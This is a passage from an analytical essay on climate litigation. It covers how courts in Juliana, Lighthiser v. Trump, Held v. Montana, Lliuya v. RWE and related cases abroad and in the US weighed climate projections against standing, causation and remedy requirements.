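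The government's lawyers objected that 205 million tonnes is less than 1 percent of the world's 37 billion, and that Jenkins had counted changes that had not happened yet, such as the repeal of appliance efficiency standards. Christensen answered that plaintiffs need not wait until all the harm is complete, and that much of the increase came from coal, some of it through an exemption already granted at Colstrip in Montana.

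Jenkins did not convert the tonnes into degrees. If the increase grows steadily between his two dates, it totals about 3.2 billion tonnes by 2035, or roughly 0.0014 degrees of warming. The EPA would later call 0.037 degrees too little to justify regulating vehicles. Local harm gave the plaintiffs a better answer to the objection that the added warming was too small. Three of them lived near the trains from a coal mine that had just received permission to operate for another 16 years, and coal dust damages lungs regardless of its effect on the global climate.

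In October, in *Lighthiser v. Trump*, Judge Christensen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana wrote that the plaintiffs had presented "overwhelming evidence" both that the climate was changing at a staggering pace and that the orders would make it worse. He found that they had shown injury and causation. He also suggested that an injunction would help, citing a June 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge California's car rules because one extra dollar of revenue would count as redress. If a dollar was enough, he reasoned, avoiding 205 million tonnes of emissions a year should be too. The comparison overstates the plaintiffs' case, because the dollar would go to the company that sued, while the benefit of the avoided emissions would be spread over the whole planet.

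He dismissed the case anyway, "reluctantly", because he thought *Juliana* left him no choice. To enforce an injunction, he would have had to examine every climate-related action by a dozen agencies since 20 January 2025 and decide whether officials had taken it because of the orders. Some of the documents before him did not mention the orders. He closed by saying he would welcome the case back if the Ninth Circuit disagreed.

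### The appeal

In June 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal in *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026) but rejected his view of causation, calling the link between the orders and the injuries "too speculative". They wrote that agencies consider many factors when they act and could take the same steps under other laws if a court blocked the orders. They cited *Clapper*, the surveillance case, for this, and expressly left open whether the plaintiffs had an injury.

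This criticism applies to Jenkins's forecast, not to the climate science. The forecast compared a world with the orders to one without them, and an energy model cannot show what the same President's officials would have done without the orders. But the judges were too quick to treat the whole chain as guesswork, because some agencies had already acted and cited the orders in doing so. The criticism is much stronger against the future actions that the plaintiffs expected.

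The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels. In April the court had issued a binding decision in *G.B. v. EPA*, another suit by young people, who claimed that the government discriminates against the young when it discounts future climate damage. *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Adler, 2026) reports that, five weeks after oral argument, the court ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing. The court did not consider whether discounting is unfair.

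The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *Lighthiser* in August 2026 (Drew 2026, *Federal Court Dismisses Youth Climate Lawsuit Challenging Trump Executive Orders*). Public Justice, an advocacy group on the plaintiffs' side, called it the first time a federal appeals court had denied judges the power to review an unconstitutional executive order. But no court has decided whether the orders are unconstitutional.

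### What the judges conceded

| Ruling | Injury | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Juliana*, Ninth Circuit, 2020 | Yes | Enough evidence for a trial | Beyond a court's power |
| *Lighthiser*, Montana, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Beyond a court's power |
| *Lighthiser*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Not decided | Too speculative | Unlikely to help, and beyond a court's power |

These rulings can be read as being about the limits of courts and not about science. The Alaska Department of Law's *Federal Judge Dismisses Youth Climate Lawsuit* (2025) took roughly this view, praising the judge for recognizing that courts cannot dictate energy policy. Alaska had joined *Lighthiser* to defend the orders.

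In *Juliana*, the majority used the plaintiffs' science to decide against them. It accepted that past and foreign emissions would keep warming the planet and that only a transformation of the energy system would be enough. If the experts had testified that ending federal leases would save plaintiff Levi Draheim's house, the judges would have needed another reason to doubt that a court order could help.

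The judges conceded less about the danger than their language suggests. Hurwitz wrote that the evidence "establishes" that emissions will wreak havoc, but he was deciding whether the plaintiffs had enough evidence for a trial. Christensen went further, since he had heard witnesses and was plainly persuaded, but he was ruling on a motion to dismiss and in places described the evidence only as what the plaintiffs "allege". Neither made a finding of fact about the future climate, unlike the Montana state judge who ruled after the trial in *Held v. Montana*.

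The concessions also do not bind the government in later cases. An earlier ruling normally settles an issue only if the result depended on it, and the plaintiffs' success on injury did not affect the result in either case. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984) that, even when the result did depend on the issue, new plaintiffs cannot use someone else's victory to stop the federal government from arguing the point again. The government therefore risked very little by staying silent, so its silence is weak evidence that it agreed with every number.

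The rulings had some value for later plaintiffs. Hayes and Peltz (2020), in *Silver Linings in the 9th Circuit's Juliana Decision*, argued that parts of the opinion would help them establish standing. Christensen used the opinion's reasoning on causation five years later, before the appeal judges overruled him. Hurwitz also hoped for a political effect, writing that the plaintiffs' evidence would make it "increasingly difficult" for the other branches to deny climate change. He was partly right, since the EPA eventually defended its repeal of the endangerment finding mainly on legal grounds, as the government had done in *Juliana*.

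### A narrower suit

*Redressability of Climate Change Injuries after Juliana* (Lifson, Bustos and Brunstein, 2020), written shortly after the ruling, advised future plaintiffs to ask for things the government could easily do under existing law, such as tightening mileage standards or ending fossil fuel leases on public land. Such an order is easier to enforce, which addresses doubts about the court's power to grant it, but it also has a smaller effect on the climate, which makes it harder to show that the order would redress the plaintiff's injury.

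On 16 November 2026, 21 young people aged 1 to 27, 16 of them plaintiffs in *Lighthiser*, asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the EPA's repeal of most of its 2024 limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Drugmand (2026), in *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump’s EPA*, reports that they challenged a single agency action because the Ninth Circuit had objected that *Lighthiser* was too sweeping. Their lawyers say the repeal will add more carbon dioxide each year than California or Australia emits from energy. The judges could strike down the repeal without supervising energy policy, but the petitioners will still have to persuade them that doing so would make a difference to the harm they face.

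## Held v. Montana (2023 and 2024): projections tried and turned into findings of fact

The US Constitution does not mention a stable climate, so the plaintiffs in *Juliana* had to argue that it implicitly protects one. Montana's 1972 constitution comes much closer to explicit protection, giving everyone a right to "a clean and healthful environment" and requiring the state to maintain and improve that environment for present and future generations. In March 2020, sixteen Montanans aged 2 to 18 sued the state under these provisions in *Held v. Montana*. The case went to a full trial, and the judge made findings of fact about the future climate.

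By then the case had narrowed to a dispute over environmental review. The Montana Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of a project, such as a coal mine, before approving it. In 2011 the Legislature told agencies to ignore effects beyond the state's borders, and they stopped analysing greenhouse gases. In April 2023 another judge ruled that they still had to consider the effects of those gases inside Montana. The Legislature responded within weeks by banning nearly all evaluation of greenhouse gases and their climate effects, inside or outside the state.

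The young people had also asked for a court-supervised plan to cut the state's emissions. Judge Kathy Seeley dismissed that request in 2021 as beyond her power, much as the Ninth Circuit had in *Juliana*. She dismissed another claim when the Legislature repealed the state's energy policy three months before the trial. That left the request to strike down the ban, which a court could easily grant.

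### What the experts projected

Seeley heard the case without a jury from 12 to 20 June 2023. The plaintiffs called 24 witnesses and the State called three. The Montana First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2023) relies on ten experts for the plaintiffs. Steven Running, an ecologist and former IPCC lead author, explained the global science. Cathy Whitlock, lead author of the state's 2017 climate assessment, gave the projections for Montana. Dan Fagre covered the glaciers he had studied for the federal government, and Jack Stanford covered rivers and lakes. A paediatrician and a psychiatrist testified about children's health, and others testified about tribal culture, state permits, emissions and renewable energy.

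| Effect | What the judge found | Emissions assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Warming in Montana by 2100, compared with 1971–2000 | 9.8°F (5.4°C) | High |
| The same | 5.6°F (3.1°C) | Intermediate |
| Days above 90°F | 11 to 30 more a year by mid-century, up to two months more by 2100 | Not stated |
| Snowpack | Continuing decline, no figure | Not stated |
| Glacier National Park | Loss of the glaciers, no date | Emissions keep rising |
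| Wildfires | Significantly worse in the coming years, no figure | No immediate cuts |

The findings about the past are more precise. Glacier National Park had about 146 glaciers in 1850 and 26 larger than 25 acres in 2015. Rivers carried about 20 percent less water in summer than in the 1960s, and the fire season was two months longer than in the 1980s. Seeley made no separate projection for smoke, but she found it was already harming the plaintiffs. Olivia Vesovich, who has asthma, felt she was suffocating after half an hour outdoors on smoky days. Floods had eroded about fifty feet of riverbank on Rikki Held's family ranch.

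Seeley stated the projections as findings of fact, citing the transcript and the experts' slides. She wrote one sentence on the models' reliability, calling them an important tool that scientists reasonably rely on and citing twelve lines of Running's testimony. Because Montana had not moved to exclude the models, she did not need the long analysis that Judge Sessions wrote in Vermont.

### What the State offered in reply

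The State's only expert at trial was Terry Anderson, an economist, who answered three questions about the size of Montana's and the world's emissions. Seeley gave his testimony no weight because it was poorly supported and contained errors. The State's other two witnesses were officials from its environmental agency. The State had also listed Judith Curry, a climatologist who thinks the IPCC expresses too much confidence in its conclusions, but it did not call her, and Seeley's findings do not mention her.

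The State had prepared to contest the case. Its answer to the complaint denied almost everything, and the two sides had taken 36 depositions and exchanged 22 expert reports. At trial, the State's lawyers objected to some evidence. When the energy engineer Mark Jacobson testified, they let in five exhibits and objected to a sixth, according to Montana First Judicial District Court's *Minute Entry for June 16, 2023* (2023).

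The state's main argument was that the science made no difference. A week before the trial, its lawyers asked the Montana Supreme Court to step in, arguing in part that the disputed facts had no bearing on whether the law was constitutional. They said the law only regulated paperwork. If so, it could not have caused glaciers to melt, and a dispute about glaciers would have distracted from that argument.

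A climate witness for the State would also have faced a difficult cross-examination. In a 2007 study of a proposed power plant, the State's own environmental agency had warned of vanishing glaciers, declining snowpack and extreme heat. Christy's testimony in Vermont had also shown that such a witness could end up making concessions under oath.

### How much an unopposed case proves

When one side supplies nearly all the evidence and the judge believes its witnesses, almost everything they say can become a finding of fact. Seeley called nearly all of the plaintiffs' experts well qualified, informative and credible. She had good reason to believe them about the warming and the glaciers, which scientists have measured. The projections needed closer scrutiny, but there was no opposing expert to question them.

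Such questions include how likely the high-emissions path is, how well the models had reproduced Montana's past climate, and how far they disagreed with one another. The findings give 9.8 degrees as a single number, without the range of results across the models. The two scenarios differ by 4.2 degrees, and Seeley didn't have to say which one the world was following.

The State's silence is some evidence that emissions are warming Montana. The State had lawyers, an expert and a strong motive, so if that claim had been badly wrong, it would probably have tried to show it. The same inference doesn't work for the amount of warming projected. Persuading Seeley that 5.6 degrees was more realistic than 9.8 would have taken days of testimony and wouldn't have helped the State's case, because either amount of warming harms Montana.

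Some errors remained in the findings. Seeley found that Montana produces 34 million tons of coal a year, but also that a 2016 permit allowed one mine to produce 176 million tons a year. The second figure is presumably a total for the life of the permit. She also found that Montana could feasibly replace all its fossil fuel energy by 2050, and perhaps as early as 2035. She relied on Jacobson for this and called the testimony on renewable energy "undisputed". Nobody had disputed it at trial, but other energy researchers had published sharp criticism of his similar plan for the whole country.

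A higher court can also drop the conditions attached to a projection. The appeal opinion repeats the figure of almost ten degrees but calls the scenario "business-as-usual", leaves out the intermediate scenario, and measures the warming from "temperatures in 2000" instead of the 1971–2000 average. Seeley had written only of a "high-emission scenario", and the new label makes a disputed assumption look like the default.

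*Held* therefore strongly supports the claim that climate change is already harming Montana, as well as the projected direction of future change. It is weak evidence that a regional projection would survive a determined challenge. Hansen's contested hearing in Vermont is a better test of that.

### The appeal: a different injury

In August 2023 Seeley struck down the ban and a companion law that stopped courts from blocking projects over greenhouse gases. She found that Montana's emissions were a substantial factor in the harm to the plaintiffs. The State asked the Montana Supreme Court to suspend the ruling during the appeal. The court refused, though Justices Jim Rice and Dirk Sandefur would have granted the request, as JURIST's *Montana Supreme Court rejects state attempt to block landmark climate ruling* reported.

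The Montana Supreme Court upheld the ruling in *Held v. State of Montana* by six votes to one in December 2024. The State told the justices that it did not dispute the findings on climate science, so they accepted those findings without review.

The justices first had to decide whether the right to a healthful environment covers the climate. The State pointed out that the delegates who wrote it had talked about local problems such as the stench in Missoula. Chief Justice Mike McGrath replied that the protection against warrantless searches covers mobile phones, which nobody had imagined when Montana adopted that protection. The trial evidence also supported covering the climate, because it showed that climate change was damaging the air, water and forests the delegates did discuss. The court did not need any particular projection to decide this question, since the damage had already begun.

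McGrath then wrote that the plaintiffs had standing because the ban itself injured them by forcing agencies to ignore a threat to a constitutional right. He called climate change "a separate injury that we do not rely on". He added that the plaintiffs' personal losses from floods and smoke would also have been enough for standing, but the result no longer depended on most of the science that Seeley had heard over seven days.

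### A small share of a shared harm

Defining the injury this way also answered the State's argument that Montana emits too little to matter. McGrath accepted that ending the ban might do little to slow global warming, but it would completely cure the injury he had identified, because agencies could consider greenhouse gases again.

He also compared the State's position to jumping off a bridge because everyone else does. The comparison is poor because a person who refuses to jump is safe, while a state that cuts its emissions alone still warms nearly as much. His better example was Lake Koocanusa, on the border, where Canadian coal mines contribute 95 percent of the selenium and Montana still regulates selenium from its own side.

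Montana's share of global carbon dioxide emissions is small, but its size depends on what one counts. Sandefur, who agreed with the result but not with much of the reasoning, used the 32 million tons a year from fuel burned in the state, about 0.09 percent of the 35 billion tons the world emits from fossil fuels. Seeley preferred 166 million tons, or about 0.5 percent, a figure that includes coal Montana exports and oil that only passes through its pipelines. By the IPCC's rule of thumb, eliminating the smaller amount every year until 2100 would prevent about 0.001 degrees Celsius of warming, and eliminating the larger amount would prevent about 0.006.

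Sandefur was right that neither amount would noticeably help the plaintiffs. He called the majority's emphasis on climate harm a "political and public policy statement of the obvious" and thought the lack of specific evidence on causation put the plaintiffs' standing in serious doubt. He accepted that they had standing only because Montana's rules on it are liberal.

The State also argued that the sixteen plaintiffs had no injury of their own because everyone in Montana suffers from climate change. The court relied on *Schoof v. Nesbit*, a 2014 case about county commissioners who made a decision without proper public notice. Any citizen could have made that complaint, but the court let one citizen sue because the constitution gives everyone the right to know. The right to a healthful environment also belongs to "all persons". McGrath wrote that if widely shared injuries did not count, nobody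 could challenge the most harmful government actions. The Ninth Circuit had drawn the opposite conclusion in *Juliana*.

### Rice's dissent

Justice Rice did not question the science. He opened with a 1950 *Saturday Evening Post* article on the warming planet and said that the urgency of climate change did not excuse plaintiffs from bringing a real dispute. They had challenged no permit or project, only a law that might affect them one day. He thought Seeley had issued a "floating judgment of generic unconstitutionality".

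Rice argued that *Schoof* did not fit because the man in that case had missed a particular meeting. In an earlier environmental case, which the majority also cited, the plaintiffs fished in and drank from a river that a particular mining licence threatened. In *Held*, by contrast, the ban would cause harm only if it led to an uninformed decision and that decision led to a harmful project. He also pointed out that the Act bars agencies from refusing a permit on the basis of an environmental review.

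That last point is his strongest, because an agency could calculate a mine's emissions, publish the figure and approve the mine anyway. The majority answered that prevention depends on forethought, and that legislators and other officials could use the information even if the review itself could not stop a project. The majority also noted that the State was making the same objection to standing in another case, where the challengers had attacked a specific permit, so if the State were right in both cases, nobody could challenge the ban.

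Rice was less convincing when he treated the ban as a law the State had not yet applied. Seeley had listed coal mines and a gas plant that the State had approved without considering their effect on the climate. The plaintiffs had not tied any of these approvals to a particular person's losses, but the agencies had been applying the ban for years.

### What the ruling reaches, and what Montana did next

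The result depends heavily on Montana's constitution. Because the right to a clean and healthful environment is fundamental there, the State had to show that the ban served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. It offered no evidence of such an interest at trial, and on appeal the court held that a ban covering every project, whatever its emissions, was not narrow. McGrath rejected the State's reliance on federal cases because the US Constitution contains no comparable right. Jones Day's *Montana Supreme Court Holds State Constitution Includes Protections Against Climate Change* (2025) stresses that the ruling has limited force elsewhere. Five months after the ruling, Eva Lighthiser, one of the sixteen plaintiffs, became the lead plaintiff in *Lighthiser v. Trump*, with Running and Jacobson again as experts. That case failed because it had no state right to rely on.

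In *Gov. Gianforte Statement on Held v. Montana Ruling* (Montana Governor's Office, 2024), Governor Greg Gianforte predicted "perpetual lawsuits" and higher energy bills. The court had decided only that the Legislature may not forbid agencies to evaluate greenhouse gases. It left open whether a given project requires such an evaluation, a question already before it in a case about a gas-fired power plant. The Legislature has since taken steps to implement the decision, but agencies were still waiting for formal guidance when Shanahan, Dillon and Poteat wrote *A Changing Regulatory Climate in Montana*. All three practise at Crowley Fleck, which helped defend the State.

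Seeley wrote that, after a review, agencies have discretion to refuse permits for fossil fuel projects that would violate the constitution. The State disagreed, and the Montana Supreme Court declined to settle the point because the permitting laws were not before it.

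## Lliuya v. RWE (2025) and other courts abroad: how likely must the harm be?

Unlike the young Montanans, who had already lived through smoke and floods, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, sued over a flood that had not happened. Lake Palcacocha, about 25 kilometres from his house, collects glacier meltwater behind a wall of rock debris. In 1941 the wall broke, and the flood killed several thousand people in Huaraz. The lake held just under 4 million cubic metres of water after a landslide in 2003 and more than 17 million by 2009.

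In November 2015 Lliuya sued the German power company RWE in Essen, where it has its headquarters. He wanted RWE to pay roughly €17,000 toward protecting his house from the lake, a share of the cost equal to RWE's share of the world's emissions.

### A neighbour's claim across an ocean

Under section 1004 of the German Civil Code, a property owner can demand that another person stop interfering with the property, and can go to court beforehand if interference threatens to occur. An owner who pays to remove the danger can recover the cost from the person responsible, without having to show that this person broke a law.

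Lliuya took RWE's share of the world's industrial carbon dioxide emissions from studies that add up emissions company by company. He first put it at 0.47 percent, and by the last hearing at 0.38 percent. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that RWE's share had shrunk during the ten years of the lawsuit. RWE disputed the figure. Its share of all carbon dioxide emissions, including those from outside industry, was just under 0.24 percent.

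Lliuya asked for a share of the cost, which avoided the problem the *Juliana* plaintiffs had, that their remedy was either too small to help or too large for a judge to supervise. As a fallback, he asked the court to make RWE drain its share of the water from the lake, which he put at 81,780 cubic metres. RWE replied that the existing drainage pipes could remove 108,000 cubic metres a day, so its entire alleged contribution would be gone in about 18 hours.

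The Essen court dismissed the case in 2016 because the danger would remain even if RWE had never emitted anything. The regional appeal court, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), disagreed. It had indicated in 2017 that the claim was legally possible, and its final judgment explains why. The judges thought that a company of RWE's size could have known since the mid-1960s that its emissions might help to melt glaciers, and that RWE's permits to run power stations did not oblige people elsewhere to put up with the damage.

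RWE had also argued that its share of emissions was too small to count, and that if it was liable, so was every motorist. The judges compared RWE with other emitters instead of with the world total. It ranked 23rd of the 81 companies on Lliuya's list, with about a tenth of the largest emitter's share. *Das Ende der Verantwortungslosigkeit* (Klein and Peters 2025), published by Germanwatch, the environmental group that backed the lawsuit, reports that the presiding judge called the motorist argument plainly wrong in law because an ordinary driver's share is not substantial.

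That comparison helps a court decide whom to hold liable, but it does not show how much RWE's emissions added to the danger in Huaraz. Mayer (2026), in *Victims in Climate Litigation*, argues that no individual can strictly be the victim of one company's emissions, because their effect on any one person is too diffuse and depends on too many other factors. Lliuya's claim partly avoids this objection because he asked for only 0.38 percent of the cost. But a company that produced 0.38 percent of the emissions did not necessarily cause 0.38 percent of the danger from a particular lake.

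The judges never took evidence on that point. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) explains that they found the claim valid on its face, meaning valid if everything Lliuya alleged was true. They then tested one allegation, that the lake threatened his house, and stopped when he failed to prove it.

### The court's own experts

In *Held*, the judge heard almost no scientific evidence against the plaintiffs. German judges can avoid such one-sided evidence by appointing their own experts. The Hamm court chose Rolf Katzenbach, a geotechnical engineer from Darmstadt, and Johannes Hübl, a specialist in alpine hazards from Vienna. In May 2022 they went to Peru with two of the judges and both sides. They inspected the house and the lake, surveyed the area by drone and met the local authorities. The two experts wrote two reports, and each side's specialists questioned them in court in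 March 2025.

Peruvian agencies had identified blocks of glacier that might break off, the largest of about 1.2 million cubic metres. The experts, Katzenbach and Hübl, simulated a block sliding into the lake, the wave it would raise, the water that would spill over the dams and the flood's path down the valley. They checked their avalanche models by hindcasting avalanches and slides from 2003, 2019 and 2021.

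The court's experts first asked whether a flood was more likely than not to reach the house within 30 years. An event with a 50 percent chance of happening in 30 years happens about once in 45 years on average. They calculated that an event of that size would raise a wave of 8 to 10 metres at the dams, but the resulting flood did not reach the house in any of their simulations.

In 2024 the judges asked for the actual probability, however small. According to Katzenbach and Hübl, the house would flood only if at least 1.4 million cubic metres of ice fell along the length of the lake and raised a wave of at least 20 metres. They fitted a statistical curve for extreme events to five falls recorded between 2003 and 2024, and estimated that such a wave comes about once in 3,000 years, which is a 1 percent chance in 30 years. In their revised simulations the water at the house was no more than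 20 centimetres deep, which would not endanger the building. One run had produced depths of one to two metres, but only on assumptions they considered unrealistic, such as all the water escaping at once.

The judges had chosen the 30-year period themselves. Lliuya pointed out that German law requires authorities to map the areas that a once-in-a-century flood would cover. The judges answered that those rules guide public planning, and that a claim for payment from one private party to another requires a more definite danger. They also doubted that anyone could forecast the lake further ahead, since floods, earthquakes and building work had changed it every few decades. The choice of period mattered less than it seems, because on the experts' estimate the chance over a full century would still be only about 3 percent.

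### Why the other side's numbers were higher

Lliuya's experts were more worried about rock than ice. Permafrost helps hold steep slopes together, and they weaken as it thaws. One of the experts, Lukas Arenson, told the court that the calculation needed a "climate factor" to account for this. With that factor, the chance of a flood wave could rise to 10 or even 20 percent, according to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) and the news report *Anden-Bauer gegen RWE* (2025).

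| Who made the estimate | What would happen | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Court's experts | Flood reaches the house | About 1% |
| The same, with a climate factor of 2 to 4 | Flood reaches the house | About 2 to 4% |
| Wilfried Haeberli, for Lliuya | Large rockfall at the lake | 21 to 38% |
| Haeberli's method, corrected by the court's experts | Large rockfall at the lake | 5.6% |
| BGC Engineering, for Lliuya | Large rockfall at the lake | 4.7% |
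| BGC before its adjustments | Large rockfall at the lake | 0.05% |

Haeberli, a retired professor at the University of Zurich, started with the record of Alpine rockfalls of more than a million cubic metres. He adjusted the rate for Peru, applied it to 10 square kilometres of slopes around the lake, and doubled or quadrupled the result to allow for warming. The court's experts replied that only seven of the 56 Alpine rockfalls happened near glaciers or permafrost, and that only half of his 10 square kilometres was relevant. They also found no evidence that warming had made the largest rockfalls more frequent, although it has clearly made small ones more frequent.

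BGC, a Canadian engineering firm, based its estimate on an inventory of rockfalls in the surrounding national park, then multiplied that estimate by ten for local conditions and by ten again for thawing permafrost. Its own satellite measurements over about seven years showed no large-scale movement of the slopes. The court's experts saw no basis for either multiplication, and the judges agreed.

The judges were right that most of these figures measure something other than the chance of the house flooding. A rockfall floods the house only if it is large enough, hits the lake at the right angle and pushes enough water over the dams. Haeberli did estimate the chance of serious damage to the house, at between 1 and 10 percent a year, but neither the judges nor their experts could see how he had reached that figure.

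The complaint about climate change is harder to dismiss. Katzenbach and Hübl estimated a once-in-3,000-years event from five events in 21 years, and the judgment gives no range of uncertainty for the estimate. They said they had allowed for warming by assuming that now-stable blocks of ice would fall. That assumption affects how large an avalanche might be, but their estimate of how often one occurs still depended on the recent past, and the slopes may behave differently as the permafrost thaws.

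They did build in some safety margins. They treated the whole barrier as if it were as low as its lowest dam, though it averages four metres higher, and they ignored a shallow stretch of the lake that would cut the spill by about a fifth. These choices exaggerate the flood from a given avalanche, which offers some protection against an error in how often avalanches occur, but nobody calculated how much.

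Boreholes would have provided better evidence, because only drilling and years of temperature readings can show where the permafrost is and whether it is thawing. The experts had planned to drill but lacked a permit, and the cost was also an obstacle. Since Lliuya had to prove the danger, the lack of borehole data counted against him.

Hours after the judgment, a glacier loaded with rock from the mountain above collapsed and buried most of the Swiss village of Blatten. The disaster shows that the process Lliuya's experts feared is real, but it is weak evidence about the slopes in Peru, where the rock and the climate are different.

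### A number that was too low

The judges had to decide whether 1 percent amounted to a threat under section 1004. German courts require serious concern about an imminent interference, a standard that sounds much like the American "certainly impending" test, but they accept a lower probability when something more valuable is at stake. The judges wrote that such a small percentage "rules out any serious concern", in Columbia Law School's translation, and dismissed the appeal.

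The court did not say what probability would have been enough, but it did say that Lliuya would still lose with a climate factor of four, because the result would be below 5 percent. His own experts had suggested a threshold of about 10 percent, which is the chance that a once-in-300-years event will happen within 30 years. The ruling therefore doesn't settle how a court should treat a later claim with a probability of 8 percent. Columbia Law School reports that the ruling has been criticized as too restrictive, but Lliuya would also have lost under his own experts' threshold.

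A more severe harm could have lowered the probability Lliuya had to prove, but the simulated flood was only twenty centimetres deep, which would damage property without threatening lives. A flood capable of destroying the house would need a still larger and rarer avalanche.

Lliuya also relied on a 1988 case in which an exploding lemonade bottle partly blinded someone in one eye. In that case the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had taken seriously a risk of less than 0.1 percent. The Hamm judges answered that a drinks company sells bottles continually, so a tiny risk per bottle adds up to regular injuries, whereas Lliuya's case concerned one company and one house. This answer is not entirely convincing, because RWE's emissions also spread a small risk over many places. The better distinction is that the person in the bottle case had already been hurt.

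The judges added that the Peruvian authorities could reduce the danger further by using the existing pipes to lower the lake by at least two metres. The authorities keep the water high because it supplies the city's drinking water. The judges thought RWE would not be responsible for any danger that remained because of that choice.

The Hamm court refused leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the result depended on the evidence in one case. Klein and Peters nevertheless call the judgment a precedent. Other German judges may well follow its reasoning on liability, but it does not bind them, and the outcome did not depend on it. *Klimaklage gegen RWE*, by the Bundestag's research service, reports that Lliuya's lawyer hoped to represent one of his neighbours. A neighbour would face the same 1 percent probability unless new evidence changed it, and such a lawsuit is slow and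 risky. Lliuya's took almost ten years, according to CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*, and the court ordered him to pay the costs of the appeal.

Four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari have brought a more promising test case in Switzerland, against the cement company Holcim over its 0.42 percent share of emissions. They are suing over rising seas, which are much easier to forecast than the collapse of one mountainside.

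### Governments that had already agreed to the science

Courts abroad have required much less proof when the defendant was a government and the claim concerned national policy. Governments have approved the IPCC's summaries, so they are badly placed to dispute them in court. The judges in these cases also did not have to estimate the risk to a particular house.

In *Urgenda v. the Netherlands*, an environmental foundation argued that the Dutch government was cutting emissions too slowly. The IPCC had reported in 2007 that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2020 for a reasonable chance of keeping warming to two degrees. The government accepted that climate change was dangerous and disputed mainly whether a court could impose a target. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25 percent. It held that the human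 rights to life and to private and family life protect people against a danger that may take decades to arrive and threatens much of the population. Mayer notes that the foundation could sue on behalf of residents in general.

Using the IPCC's range to set a Dutch target was more open to dispute than the science. The range applied to developed countries as a group, and climate models can't determine how to divide the effort fairly among them. The court therefore ordered the lowest figure in the range and relied on years of international agreements that had repeated the range.

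The European Court of Human Rights treated the science similarly in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women and four individual members complained that weak climate policy exposed them to deadly heatwaves. The court relied heavily on the IPCC's reports and noted that neither Switzerland nor the other governments taking part had challenged them. It found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because the country had not set a limit on its remaining emissions and had missed an earlier target.

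The four women lost their individual claims, and only the association could sue. The court required individuals to show intense personal exposure to the harm and a pressing need for protection, and Mayer quotes its view that the women could protect themselves through "reasonable measures of personal adaptation". The court could therefore use the projections to judge a country's policy, but not to find that a particular person was a victim. Lliuya had a similar problem.

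In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. It recorded general agreement among the participating states that the IPCC's reports are the best available science. It said that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the risk depends on both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. But the opinion is not binding, and the court was not deciding a claim for compensation. A state seeking compensation would still have to prove a sufficiently direct and certain link between another state's wrongful conduct and its own loss.

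An Australian case shows that a government may risk little by accepting the projections. Eight young people sued the environment minister to stop her from approving an extension to a coal mine in New South Wales. The extension would lead to about 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, which one expert estimated would warm the planet by one eighteen-thousandth of a degree. The minister called no climate experts. In 2021 a judge accepted the young people's evidence, including a projection that about a million of Australia's children would need hospital care for heat stress at least once in their lives. He held that the minister owed them a duty of care when deciding on the mine.

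In March 2022 three appeal judges unanimously overturned that ruling in *Minister for the Environment v. Sharma*, although both sides still agreed on the threat from climate change. Each judge had different objections to the duty, and a more certain forecast would not have resolved any of them. Chief Justice James Allsop thought a court could not set the duty without deciding climate policy, which was a matter for the government. Justice Jonathan Beach thought the minister's connection to the children was not close enough, and that she could become liable to an unlimited number of people. Justice Michael Wheelahan held that the environmental law under which she approved mines did not create the kind of relationship that a duty requires.

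## State and city damages suits, and the climate chapter removed from the judges' manual

Lliuya wanted one company to pay a small share of the cost of protecting his house. American cities, counties and states are making similar claims against the oil industry, for far larger sums. The first, in California, sued in 2017. By September 2026 more than two dozen suits were pending and none had reached trial, according to Climate Solutions News (2026).

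### A bill for damage that has not happened yet

State and city governments are suing for billions of dollars to cope with wildfires, rising seas and severe storms, Fortune (2026) reports. They do not ask judges to limit emissions, and they rely mostly on ordinary state law. The city and county of Boulder, for example, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) lists Boulder's claims as nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment and civil conspiracy, based partly on advertising that allegedly misled the public about climate change.

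| Who sued | Year | Main harms | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and Oakland | 2017 | Flooding from rising seas | A judge dismissed the suits in 2018, and an appeal court revived them in 2020 |
| Boulder, city and county | 2018 | Wildfire, drought, floods | The US Supreme Court heard argument in October 2026 |
| Honolulu | 2020 | Coastal flooding and erosion | The US Supreme Court turned down the companies' appeal in January 2025 |
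| State of Hawaii | 2025 | Rising seas, wildfire | A federal judge dismissed the US government's attempt to block the suit in 2026 |

The states and cities are asking for money, as Lliuya did, which avoids the problem that ended *Juliana*. But they have to prove an amount, and part of it is for damage that hasn't happened yet. Courts often award future losses to someone who has already been injured, and a city that builds a sea wall pays for it before the flood arrives. The cost of the wall still depends on its height, which depends on a projection.

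San Mateo County, one of the first to sue, put a 93 percent chance on a "devastating" three-foot flood before 2050. In a Texas court in 2018, ExxonMobil pointed out that the county had told its bond investors it could not predict whether or when sea level rise would happen. The inconsistency was real, although lawyers write bond documents to avoid promising anything. At a trial, the county would need an expert to defend the 93 percent estimate under oath, but nine years after the county sued, no one has had to do so.

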